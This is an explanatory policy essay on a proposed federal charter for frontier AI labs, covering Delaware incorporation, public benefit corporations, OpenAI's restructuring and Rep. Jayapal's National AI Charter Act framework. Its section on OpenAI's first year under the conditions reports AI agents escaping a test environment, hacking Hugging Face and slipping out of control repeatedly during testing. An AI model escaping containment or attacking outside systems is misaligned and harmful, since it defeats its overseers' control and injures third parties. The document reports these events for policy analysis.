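# A federal charter for frontier AI labs: design choices and objections

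## What a corporate charter does and who grants one to AI labs today

Under a proposed federal charter, Congress, or an authority it sets up, would approve the corporate structure of each American frontier AI lab and enforce its terms. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Today these companies get their charters from a state, usually Delaware, which grants one to anybody who files the right papers and pays the fee.

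Simmons (2021), in *The Federal Option*, traces more than 200 years of American debate about federal corporate charters, during which Congress never adopted a general chartering law. Most advocates wanted to curb the power of large corporations and make their managers more accountable. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, applied the idea to AI, calling for a federal charter for frontier labs as an alternative to state incorporation. In October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a framework for a National AI Charter Act, but she had not introduced it as a bill by late November. Judging these plans requires knowing what a charter can do and what the labs' current charters already do.

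### What incorporation gives a company

Incorporation turns a business into a legal person, separate from the people who own it. The company can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Its shareholders have limited liability. If the company cannot pay its debts, creditors can take its assets but ordinarily cannot pursue the shareholders' houses and savings, so shareholders ordinarily risk only the money they invested. The company also has perpetual life, meaning it continues when its founders die, leave or sell their shares.

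These privileges are nearly indispensable to a frontier lab. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Few investors would have bought shares if they could be held personally liable for harm caused by the company's models.

American legislatures once granted these privileges to one company at a time, through special charters. General incorporation laws, which are open to everyone, have since replaced that system. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, any person, resident or not, may form a corporation for any lawful business by filing a certificate of incorporation with a state office, and no official considers whether the business is a good idea.

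That certificate is the charter. It only has to include a name, an address, a statement of purpose that can be as broad as "any lawful act", and the shares the company may issue. Open Casebook, a collection of free legal textbooks, explains that many of these items just tell the state how to reach the people responsible, and that some may be left over from when charters were discretionary. The optional contents matter more for AI labs, because a company can use them to create classes of shares with different votes and decide who elects which directors.

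A company can also rewrite its charter. Willison (2026), a software developer, compared Anthropic's certificates and found that the 2021 version committed the company to developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The board and shareholders must vote for such a change, and the company must make a new filing, but Delaware does not rule on whether the new purpose is better.

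### Why a California lab can have a Delaware charter

Anthropic has its head office in San Francisco, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that a company files with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public, lists Delaware as its state of incorporation. This arrangement is workable because, under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company's directors, officers and shareholders, wherever the company does its work. If an Anthropic shareholder sued the directors in a California court for neglecting their duties, the judge would apply Delaware law to decide what those duties were.

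The doctrine exists for a practical reason, since a company with shareholders in fifty states cannot elect its board under fifty sets of rules. It also lets founders choose the state law they prefer, so states compete for their filings. Delaware has largely won that competition. Simmons puts its share of publicly traded American corporations at over 60% and describes its statute and court decisions as, in effect, national corporate law.

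The doctrine covers only a company's internal affairs, however. California's rules on employment, pollution and consumer fraud still apply to a Delaware-chartered lab that works in California. The doctrine also does not limit Congress, since it determines only which state's law applies. Simmons notes that federal statutes already govern some internal matters, including executive pay, auditing and the make-up of boards.

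Simmons and Frazier disagree about this arrangement. Simmons considers Delaware's performance imperfect but adequate, and thinks replacing Delaware is not worth the upheaval. Frazier argues that states lack the resources and political will to hold large companies to account, and that a patchwork of state enforcement leaves labs and investors uncertain. But Simmons was writing in 2021 about corporations in general, and his conclusion does not settle the matter for companies that warn of catastrophe in their own prospectuses.

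### Charters, licences and ordinary rules

Suppose a company wants to run ferries across a harbour. The state where its founders file grants it a charter, which creates the company and sets its purpose and how it chooses directors. A licence from the harbour authority allows it to carry passengers. Ordinary regulation, such as a rule that every boat must have enough life jackets, binds every ferry company without requiring an application.

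The difference is clearest in the penalties. The company pays a fine for missing life jackets. If the authority withdraws the licence, the ferries stay in dock, but the company still exists and can sell them or go into another business. If a court revokes the charter, the company comes to an end, and someone has to sell its property and pay its creditors.

For AI, a duty to test models for dangerous abilities would be ordinary regulation, and a requirement to get permission before releasing a model would be a licence. A charter also covers the company's purpose, who sits on its board, and whether investors can remove directors, which regulation and licences usually do not. The distinction can be unclear, because a government can attach conditions about boards and purposes to a licence, and a licence with enough of these conditions does much of what a charter does.

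"Federal charter" can mean two different things. In Frazier's version, it would replace state incorporation, and a single authority such as Congress would review each lab's structure. Other proposals keep the state charter and add a federal permission.

A drafter has to decide early whether a federal charter will replace the company's state charter or add a federal permission on top of it. Under full replacement, Delaware law no longer governs the company's internal affairs, so Congress must write rules for everything from share transfers to contested board elections, or borrow a state's. If the charter only adds a permission, Delaware law still governs whatever the federal terms do not cover. Revoking the permission would stop the company's frontier work without dissolving the company.

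### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted a Delaware corporate form called the public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company that differs from an ordinary corporation in its directors' duties. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter commits the company to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

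The duty is weaker than it sounds. Directors must balance the interests but need not put any of them first. They satisfy the duty if they are well informed and have no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018), they also owe members of the public no duty on account of the public benefit. Someone injured by an unsafe model might sue over the injury, but could not sue the board for striking the wrong balance.

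Only shareholders with at least 2% of the company's shares can do that, under the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023). If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

Anthropic's stock market listing therefore greatly reduced the stake a plaintiff needs. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* puts the company's value at listing at $1.5 trillion, of which 2% is $30 billion. At the offering price of $83 a share, which Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18, about 24,100 shares meet the $2 million test. A pension fund or a wealthy critic could easily hold that many. At OpenAI, which has not listed its shares, a plaintiff still needs 2% of the company.

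It is unknown how courts would treat such a suit against a company of this size. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story, calls it uncharted territory and reports experts' view that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring its own benefit to society. In the story, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors could not properly refuse Elon Musk's very high bid even if they thought him the wrong owner, whereas directors of a PBC could have weighed other considerations. So the PBC form protects a board that wants to put safety ahead of money, but does little to compel an unwilling board to do so.

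### What a state attorney general can do

A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors stray from its purpose. State law gives that task to the attorney general, who can investigate the charity, take its directors to court and object when it tries to turn charitable assets to private use.

OpenAI came under this kind of supervision because its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In Frazier's account, OpenAI in effect made a contract with California and Delaware to pursue its mission, which gave both states' attorneys general a say when it later sought to restructure.

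An attorney general has no comparable say over the purpose of an ordinary company. The office can sue a business for fraud or for breaking consumer law, and Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its corporate powers. But no attorney general can vet Meta's directors or require them to put public safety first. Becoming a PBC does little to change this, because the Delaware statute, on its face, lets only shareholders sue over the balancing duty.

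### The legal form of five leading labs

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025, controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints every director of the company (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*), and nearly all of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a share offering in June 2026 but has since delayed the offering.

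SpaceX acquired the parent of xAI, Musk's AI company, on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and a special class of shares lets Musk elect a majority of its board. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026) reports that Nevada records list SpaceX as xAI's "managing member", the usual term for an owner who runs a limited liability company.

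Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Founders control both Alphabet and Meta through shares that carry extra votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic also has such shares. The entries for Alphabet and Meta are based on their 2024 annual reports and are older than the rest, so a drafter should check them against later filings.

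| Lab | Legal form | State of incorporation | Who controls the board | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit, not listed | Delaware | OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | Gioino, June 2026 |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed since November 2026 | Delaware | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders' company has 50.1% of the vote on the other seats | Anthropic, October 2026 |
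| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Delaware (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through a majority of Alphabet's votes | Alphabet's annual report for 2024 |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Delaware | Mark Zuckerberg, through a majority of the votes | Meta's annual report for 2024 |
| xAI | Subsidiary of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation listed since June 2026 | Texas (SpaceX); Nevada records for xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | SpaceX, June 2026 |

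### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust shows how much a company can arrange without asking any government. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company and together hold a single special share that lets them elect a majority of the board, or four of the seven directors by NPR's count. The fourth seat is less secure. The trust nominates this director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which retells an Associated Press report. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and one of its founders, is to sit on that committee, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*.

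The trust can also be ended. In June 2026 Gioino reported that a supermajority of investors could do so. By the time of the listing, NPR described a different route, which requires agreement from all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees could use this route to neutralise the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a risky model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the two groups together can overrule the trustees.

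No public official had to consent to any of these terms. The SEC cleared Anthropic's registration statement on November 18, 2026, but that process concerns what a company tells investors. The prospectus cover carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares.

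## OpenAI's restructuring and the argument for federal approval

Anthropic wrote its own governance terms, but OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it could adopt its present structure. They examined its plans for more than a year and agreed not to object in return for 20 conditions. Frazier published his case for a federal charter during that review, in May 2025, and used it as his main evidence.

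### From nonprofit to capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million and left its board in 2018, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

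By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations could not pay for frontier models. They set up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and any profit above that cap would go to the nonprofit. The operating agreement, which Frazier quotes, put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control. Under the plan it published that December, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold a minority stake and fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

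Charity law gave Delaware and California authority to review the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that do business or hold assets in his state, even if they incorporated elsewhere.

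Money was at stake as well as control, since a charity that gives up a valuable asset should receive a fair price for it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen estimated that OpenAI's for-profit side would owe a premium of at least $30 billion (The Markup, 2025). OpenAI's board chair promised that the nonprofit would get full value for its stake (Axios, *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General*, 2024).

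### The "Not for Private Gain" letters and the reversal

In April 2025 a group of researchers, academics and AI experts published an open letter, "Not for Private Gain", to the two attorneys general. They urged the officials to ask OpenAI how the plan served its mission and to keep the nonprofit in control. A separate coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions".

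By then OpenAI had already changed course. On May 5 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC, and it credited civic leaders and talks with the two attorneys general. It may also have wanted to guard against a takeover. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited bid. The attorneys general deserve some of the credit for the reversal, but perhaps not all of it.

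Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee and one of the letter's organisers, told Frazier that the announcement had "little impact" on his concerns. OpenAI's existing duty required it to put its mission first, but the directors of an ordinary PBC do not have to. Hedley and a smaller group wrote to the attorneys general again on May 12, pointing out that the restructuring would also remove the cap on investors' profits.

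### What the attorneys general obtained

The two offices announced their terms on October 28, 2025. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and California signed an agreement with OpenAI. The table draws on that agreement, which the California Department of Justice (2025) published, and on Not For Private Gain's analysis of its gaps. Most of the terms also appear in Delaware's statement.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
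|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Two-thirds of shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in twelve months |
| Mission | The company shares the nonprofit's mission, and its directors consider nothing else on safety and security | Directors can weigh profit in other decisions, such as lobbying |
| Safety committee | A committee of the nonprofit can require safeguards or halt a release | A September 2024 document, unpublished as of November 2025, defines some of its powers |
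| Separate directors | The committee's chair and, within a year, one more nonprofit director stay off the company's board | All the others can sit on both boards |
| Independence | Most of the company's directors are independent of management | The company's own board decides who is independent |
| Reporting | The company reports publicly each year, and its senior staff meet California's office quarterly | The agreement does not list what they must disclose at the meetings |
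| Notice | California gets 21 days' warning of a change of control, a new mission, weaker nonprofit rights or a move out of the state | The state gets no veto |
| Experts | The nonprofit pays for experts whom California hires to review those changes | The payment does not cover routine safety monitoring |

OpenAI also had to keep the OpenAI Charter, which is a statement of principles rather than a corporate charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise does not legally bind the company because it is missing from the certificate of incorporation.

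Several of the conditions share a weakness. The nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares, and its board alone decides whether to give them up. Because the two boards overlap heavily, the same people would decide whether to end the supervision of their own business.

The two offices did not preserve the profit caps or OpenAI's commitment that the nonprofit would govern AGI once it existed. In exchange, the nonprofit got 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this right rewards the nonprofit for favouring speed. Its organisers still judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, although contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory"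 because it had never imposed its values on the business.

The agreement is a useful precedent for drafting a federal charter. It covers the usual contents of a charter: purpose, board seats, ownership, reporting and outside experts. A government obtained all of these from a frontier lab by negotiation.

### The first year under the conditions

OpenAI has met the requirement that is easiest to check. On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as its second director with no seat on the company's board. The nonprofit's other nine directors still serve on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year.

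The conditions on conflicts of interest are harder to apply because the agreement calls for "robust" policies without defining them. According to the *Report Card*'s account of court evidence, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement took effect. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. The contract looks bad, but the agreement contains no test for whether it was a breach. The *Report Card* also holds that OpenAI must properly staff the safety committee. The agreement entitles the nonprofit to reasonable staff and resources from the company, but it sets no minimum for the committee.

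A much more serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that by OpenAI's account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The safety committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so the nonprofit had authority over this kind of testing, but this did not prevent the attack.

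Delaware responded with an investigative subpoena a year after approving the restructuring (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California served its own on October 1 (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the nonprofit and the company on November 16. Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

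California based its claims on ordinary state law, namely public nuisance and unfair competition. It could bring the same claims against Meta or Google, neither of which has ever been a charity. California also has a signed agreement about OpenAI's governance but sued without relying on it, perhaps because the agreement includes little about how a lab should contain its experiments.

The complaint also raises doubts about whether the reporting terms work. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and that it only recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, a year of scheduled meetings did not give the state basic facts about the company's safety record.

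### Musk's suit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". He asked for $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. A win could have undone what the attorneys general had negotiated.

Musk lost because he sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury in Oakland, California, found that any harm he suffered occurred too long before he sued in 2024, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict. Musk promised to appeal.

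The verdict suggests that private lawsuits are an unreliable way to hold a lab to its purpose, since a donor can lose by waiting too long to sue. That makes the choice of public enforcer more important. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether the restructuring was lawful.

### Frazier's argument and where it came from

Frazier's argument in May 2025 had four premises:

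1. Two state attorneys general were deciding a question of national importance.
2. States lack the resources and the political will to hold large companies to account.
3. Uneven enforcement leaves labs and investors guessing, and lets large labs gamble on strained readings of the law, perhaps at the expense of smaller rivals.
4. A single federal authority would apply one standard, could have as much money as Congress chose to give it, and would be easier for the public to watch.

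Frazier had argued for the second premise before the OpenAI dispute. His article in The Regulatory Review, *The Antitrust Guarantee*, said that Delaware requires little of the companies it charters and cannot enforce even those requirements on 1.4 million of them. A shorter version for general readers, The Fulcrum's *An untapped constitutional clause could rein in big tech*, blamed state governments for failing to curb Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. At that stage he proposed a milder remedy, in which Congress would insist that states enforce certain minimum charter terms but states would continue to charter companies.

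Frazier's earlier essay *Rediscovering and Realizing the Anti-Power-Concentration Principle* fits less well with his later proposal. It warned about unchecked power in federal agencies as well as in corporations, and said that the drafters of the Constitution agreed to deny the federal government the power to incorporate companies. Frazier may have good reasons for treating AI as a special case, but anyone who shares his earlier worry will want to know what would check a single federal authority over the labs.

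### Two officials and a national question

The first premise is descriptively true. Voters in 48 states had no say in choosing either attorney general, and the other two states had their own interests in the outcome.

California's agreement with OpenAI reflects the state's economic interest in the company. It opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue and commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties. The AI industry brought California $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

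Delaware earns money from incorporating companies. A state panel has drafted a law that would let approved companies run by AI operate in a 30-month trial, with liability protection for their owners. State Representative Frank Burns told Delaware Public Media that he sees the plan as a way to bring in more incorporation revenue, and that a federal takeover of corporate law could end the state's incorporation business (*Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026).

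But the premise does not support Frazier's argument. The two officials had a say because OpenAI was a charity. No attorney general reviewed the founders' voting control at Meta or Alphabet, or the trust at Anthropic. The leading labs also don't face a patchwork of corporate law, since one state's law, usually Delaware's, governs each lab's board. The usual problem is that nobody reviews a lab's structure. That is arguably a better reason for a federal charter than Frazier's, but a drafter who relies on it should not cite OpenAI as a typical case.

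### State resources and will

Frazier's doubts about the states were reasonable when he wrote. Axios had reported that Delaware was known for a fairly hands-off approach to companies and nonprofits. Musk's side went further and responded to Delaware's review by arguing that the state had already failed to do its job, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late*.

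Since then, states have appeared willing to confront AI companies. By June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack. On October 14, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state courts over how it designed and marketed ChatGPT (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). But these cases concern harm to users and the public, so they do not show that a state would police the corporate purpose of a lab that had never been a charity.

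The evidence on resources is mixed. Delaware hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the restructuring, and California required OpenAI's nonprofit to pay for some of the experts the state may need later. So a small office can hire people with the skills to judge a corporate deal. But California's complaint lists only eight lawyers besides Bonta, in a case against one of the most valuable private companies in the world.

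Understanding what happens inside a lab is much harder. Lawyers and bankers can assess a share structure, but they cannot easily tell whether a test environment will contain hundreds of capable agents. Frazier's second premise is strongest here, although a federal authority would need the same kind of technical staff and would have to compete with the labs to hire them.

### Uneven enforcement and uniform rules

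Frazier gives no example of a smaller lab that lost out because a larger one exploited a gap in state law. In the case he discusses, the burden fell on OpenAI, a very large lab, which spent more than a year negotiating over its structure while its main competitors faced no similar review. Investors did have to wait until October 2025 to know which rights the nonprofit would keep. But a federal authority could also take a year to decide, and its decisions would be predictable only if the law gave it clear standards.

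The argument for uniformity is stronger for AI safety rules, which do vary by state. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California's SB 53 generally gives them 15 days. A federal charter alone would not remove that difference, because both laws regulate a company's conduct regardless of who chartered it. Congress would have to preempt them explicitly or write charter terms that conflict with them.

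Congress could also make safety rules uniform without chartering anyone. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) describes an "emerging consensus" in state safety laws and asks for a national framework built on it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, explains that this "reverse federalism" would write the main points of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law. OpenAI has an obvious interest in dealing with one regulator. Still, its proposal shows that the case for a charter has to rest on the control it adds over a lab's purpose, board and ownership.

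Two offices examined OpenAI's plan under separate laws, so if one had missed a problem or bowed to pressure, the other could still have objected. A single federal authority would lack that check, and if it approved a bad structure, there might be nobody left to object.

### Whether Congress would have obtained more

The two attorneys general had limited staff and no power over AI as such, but they helped reverse a plan that would have ended nearly all public oversight of OpenAI's business. They could protect a charity's assets and purpose and threaten to go to court, but they could not set terms for OpenAI's competitors. This weakened their position, because every demand they made of OpenAI risked putting it at a disadvantage to labs without the same duties.

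Congress could apply the same terms to every lab. It could also have asked for things the attorneys general did not get, such as a duty to put the mission first in all decisions, or a state-style agreement with a veto instead of 21 days' notice. It is doubtful that Congress would have done so. The clearest reaction from a member of Congress at the time came from Senator Chris Coons of Delaware. In his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), he said he was "thrilled" and praised the flexibility the deal gave the company.

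Federal action after the Hugging Face attack took effect more slowly than state action. Senators on a homeland security subcommittee sent Altman questions, as Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reported, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bonta and attorneys general from both parties had already asked Congress to regulate large AI developers. So even the officials whose work Frazier wanted to replace see a need for federal rules. They did not ask for a federal charter, however, and Bonta has fought federal attempts to block state AI laws.

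Frazier is probably right that Congress could make the process more open. The attorneys general negotiated in private and published the results, and outsiders had to influence them through letters and petitions. A chartering law could require public hearings, published drafts and written reasons for each approval. But those benefits would come from the procedure Congress wrote into the law, and a federal official negotiating in private would be no easier to watch than a state one.

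## The National AI Charter Act and the federal charter plans before it

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, wants every AI company in the United States to hold a federal charter. At a September 2026 hearing on AI and surveillance, she said a bill was coming and compared the charter to the one banks hold, News India Times reported. On October 1 she published a framework for a National AI Charter Act. It goes much further than Frazier's earlier proposal that a single authority review how frontier labs govern themselves. Jayapal's framework adds rules on market power, personal data, pay and taxes.

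According to Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), the charter would subject companies to constant federal supervision, strict safety requirements and limits on what else they can own, modeled on national bank charters. It would also require federal testing before release, modeled on the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

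### Who would need a charter and who would grant it

An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Every charter would need reapproval after ten years. The Authority would also oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Charter fees would fund the Authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it.

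Congress would therefore decide on companies one at a time, much as legislatures did when they granted special charters. OpenAI, Anthropic and the parent companies of Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI are all worth far more than $1 billion, so every leading lab would need a decision from Congress. The Authority would approve mainly start-ups, but it would also supervise the large companies.

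Jayapal describes the charter as a condition for entering and staying in the AI industry. That sounds like a federal permission in addition to a state charter, whereas Frazier wanted to replace state incorporation. Jayapal also promises in her release that the new powers would not replace existing federal, state or local laws, so Delaware's corporation law would presumably stay in place.

### Duties inside the company

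Each company's board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The company would have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm.

This duty is stricter than the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC), which only shareholders can enforce. Under the framework, state attorneys general could enforce the federal requirements.

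The certifications may be weaker than they look, because perjury means swearing to something one does not believe. An executive who doesn't know about a failure commits no crime by certifying that all is well. OpenAI, for example, says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim. A bill could address this by also requiring executives to certify what they did to look for problems.

### What a chartered company could own

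A company could own AI infrastructure, including chips and cloud computing, or AI systems, but not both. Jayapal wants to stop companies that supply infrastructure from controlling the models that depend on it. Chartered companies also could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The framework would ban interlocking executive boards, cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals between companies. Any company that used its dominance to suppress competitors or lock in users could face an order to separate its businesses.

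When asked at a conference in Washington on December 1, 2026, Jayapal said the rule would require Amazon, the largest employer in her district, to divest either the cloud infrastructure or the AI systems of Amazon Web Services. Saxena (2026) reports her answer in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* and compares the plan to the separation of commercial from investment banking after the 1929 crash.

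Amazon's case shows how far the ownership rules might go. Amazon Web Services rents out computing power, offers other companies' models and develops its own, called Nova. Even if Amazon sold the cloud business to keep its models, it would still be a retailer, and a chartered AI company could not own a retail business. Google DeepMind shares a parent with a search engine, Meta runs social networks, and SpaceX owns the social network X as well as xAI. On a plain reading, all three labs would have to leave their corporate groups, or the groups would have to give up some of their main businesses.

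### Testing, shutdown orders and penalties

Before releasing a high-risk AI system, companies would have to show that it is safe in an isolated government testing facility and get federal approval. Government officials and certified nonprofits could test it again once it was in use. Companies would also have to maintain an emergency shutdown mechanism that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order.

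In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal writes that the system would ban models with "rogue capabilities and catastrophic risks". She gives as examples any scenario in which AI could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or facilitate crime. Read literally, the last example would rule out almost every general-purpose model, since any model that can write emails can write fraudulent ones. A bill would need a threshold, such as one based on how much a model adds to what a criminal could already do.

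The emphasis on release also leaves a gap, because a rule about release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which involved experimental models. The general duty to prevent harm would have applied, and an inspector could have ordered a shutdown, but only after learning of the attack, which OpenAI had missed. Much would depend on whether Jayapal's "round-the-clock federal oversight" would include inspectors watching experiments inside the labs.

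In her article, Jayapal promises to shut down companies that refuse the terms, break them or endanger the public, and says executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offences. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes revocation more narrowly, as a possible punishment for particularly egregious conduct, and calls it a corporate death penalty. If companies keep their state charters, that phrase fits OpenAI, which has little other business, better than Amazon, which would survive the loss of its AI business.

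### Terms on data, work and taxes

Much of the framework concerns data, pricing and labour rather than losing control of AI. Companies could not use copyrighted works, trade secrets or people's likenesses without permission and payment. They also could not use certain surveillance data, including records of location, shopping and health, or use surveillance to set individual prices. They would have to recognise and bargain with unions, and could not force employees to train the systems meant to replace them. A "Monopoly Data Tax" on certain uses of data would help fund AI Bonds, which are payments to Americans.

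Jayapal has a political reason for putting all of this in one law. She argues in her release that lobbyists have defeated earlier efforts by splitting a broad coalition of victims into single-issue fights and stalling each bill. A combined law could hold together parents, artists, unions and people worried about catastrophe, but it would also unite the opponents. A cloud company that could accept safety testing has good reason to fight a bill that would break it up, and employers who care little about testing or breakups might object to the labour terms.

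### What the framework leaves undefined

The biggest gap is the definition of "AI company". Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework does not provide one or explain how the ownership restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures.

A narrow definition would cover companies that train advanced models. A wider one would add the thousands of businesses that build products on somebody else's model, and the widest would include an insurer that uses AI to process claims. The published terms support different definitions. Testing in isolated government facilities makes sense for a frontier lab. But Jayapal also wants to stop AI from denying people healthcare, housing or public benefits, and insurers and landlords often make those decisions.

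Under the widest definition, a ten-person software firm that added a chatbot to its product might need a charter, an independent safety officer and a union representative on its board.

The $1 billion threshold raises a similar problem. Google DeepMind has no share price of its own, so a bill would have to say whether the lab's value or Alphabet's counts. A start-up can also pass $1 billion in a single funding round, so the bill would have to say whether the company could then keep the Authority's charter until renewal or would need a vote in Congress immediately. Neither problem is hard to fix, but until Jayapal fixes them, nobody can say how many companies her plan would cover.

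### Supporters and critics

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, endorsed the framework. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, she compared AI companies to banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which must accept government conditions before they can open for business. Sacha Haworth, director of the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, also praised the framework, saying it would punish companies that release dangerous products.

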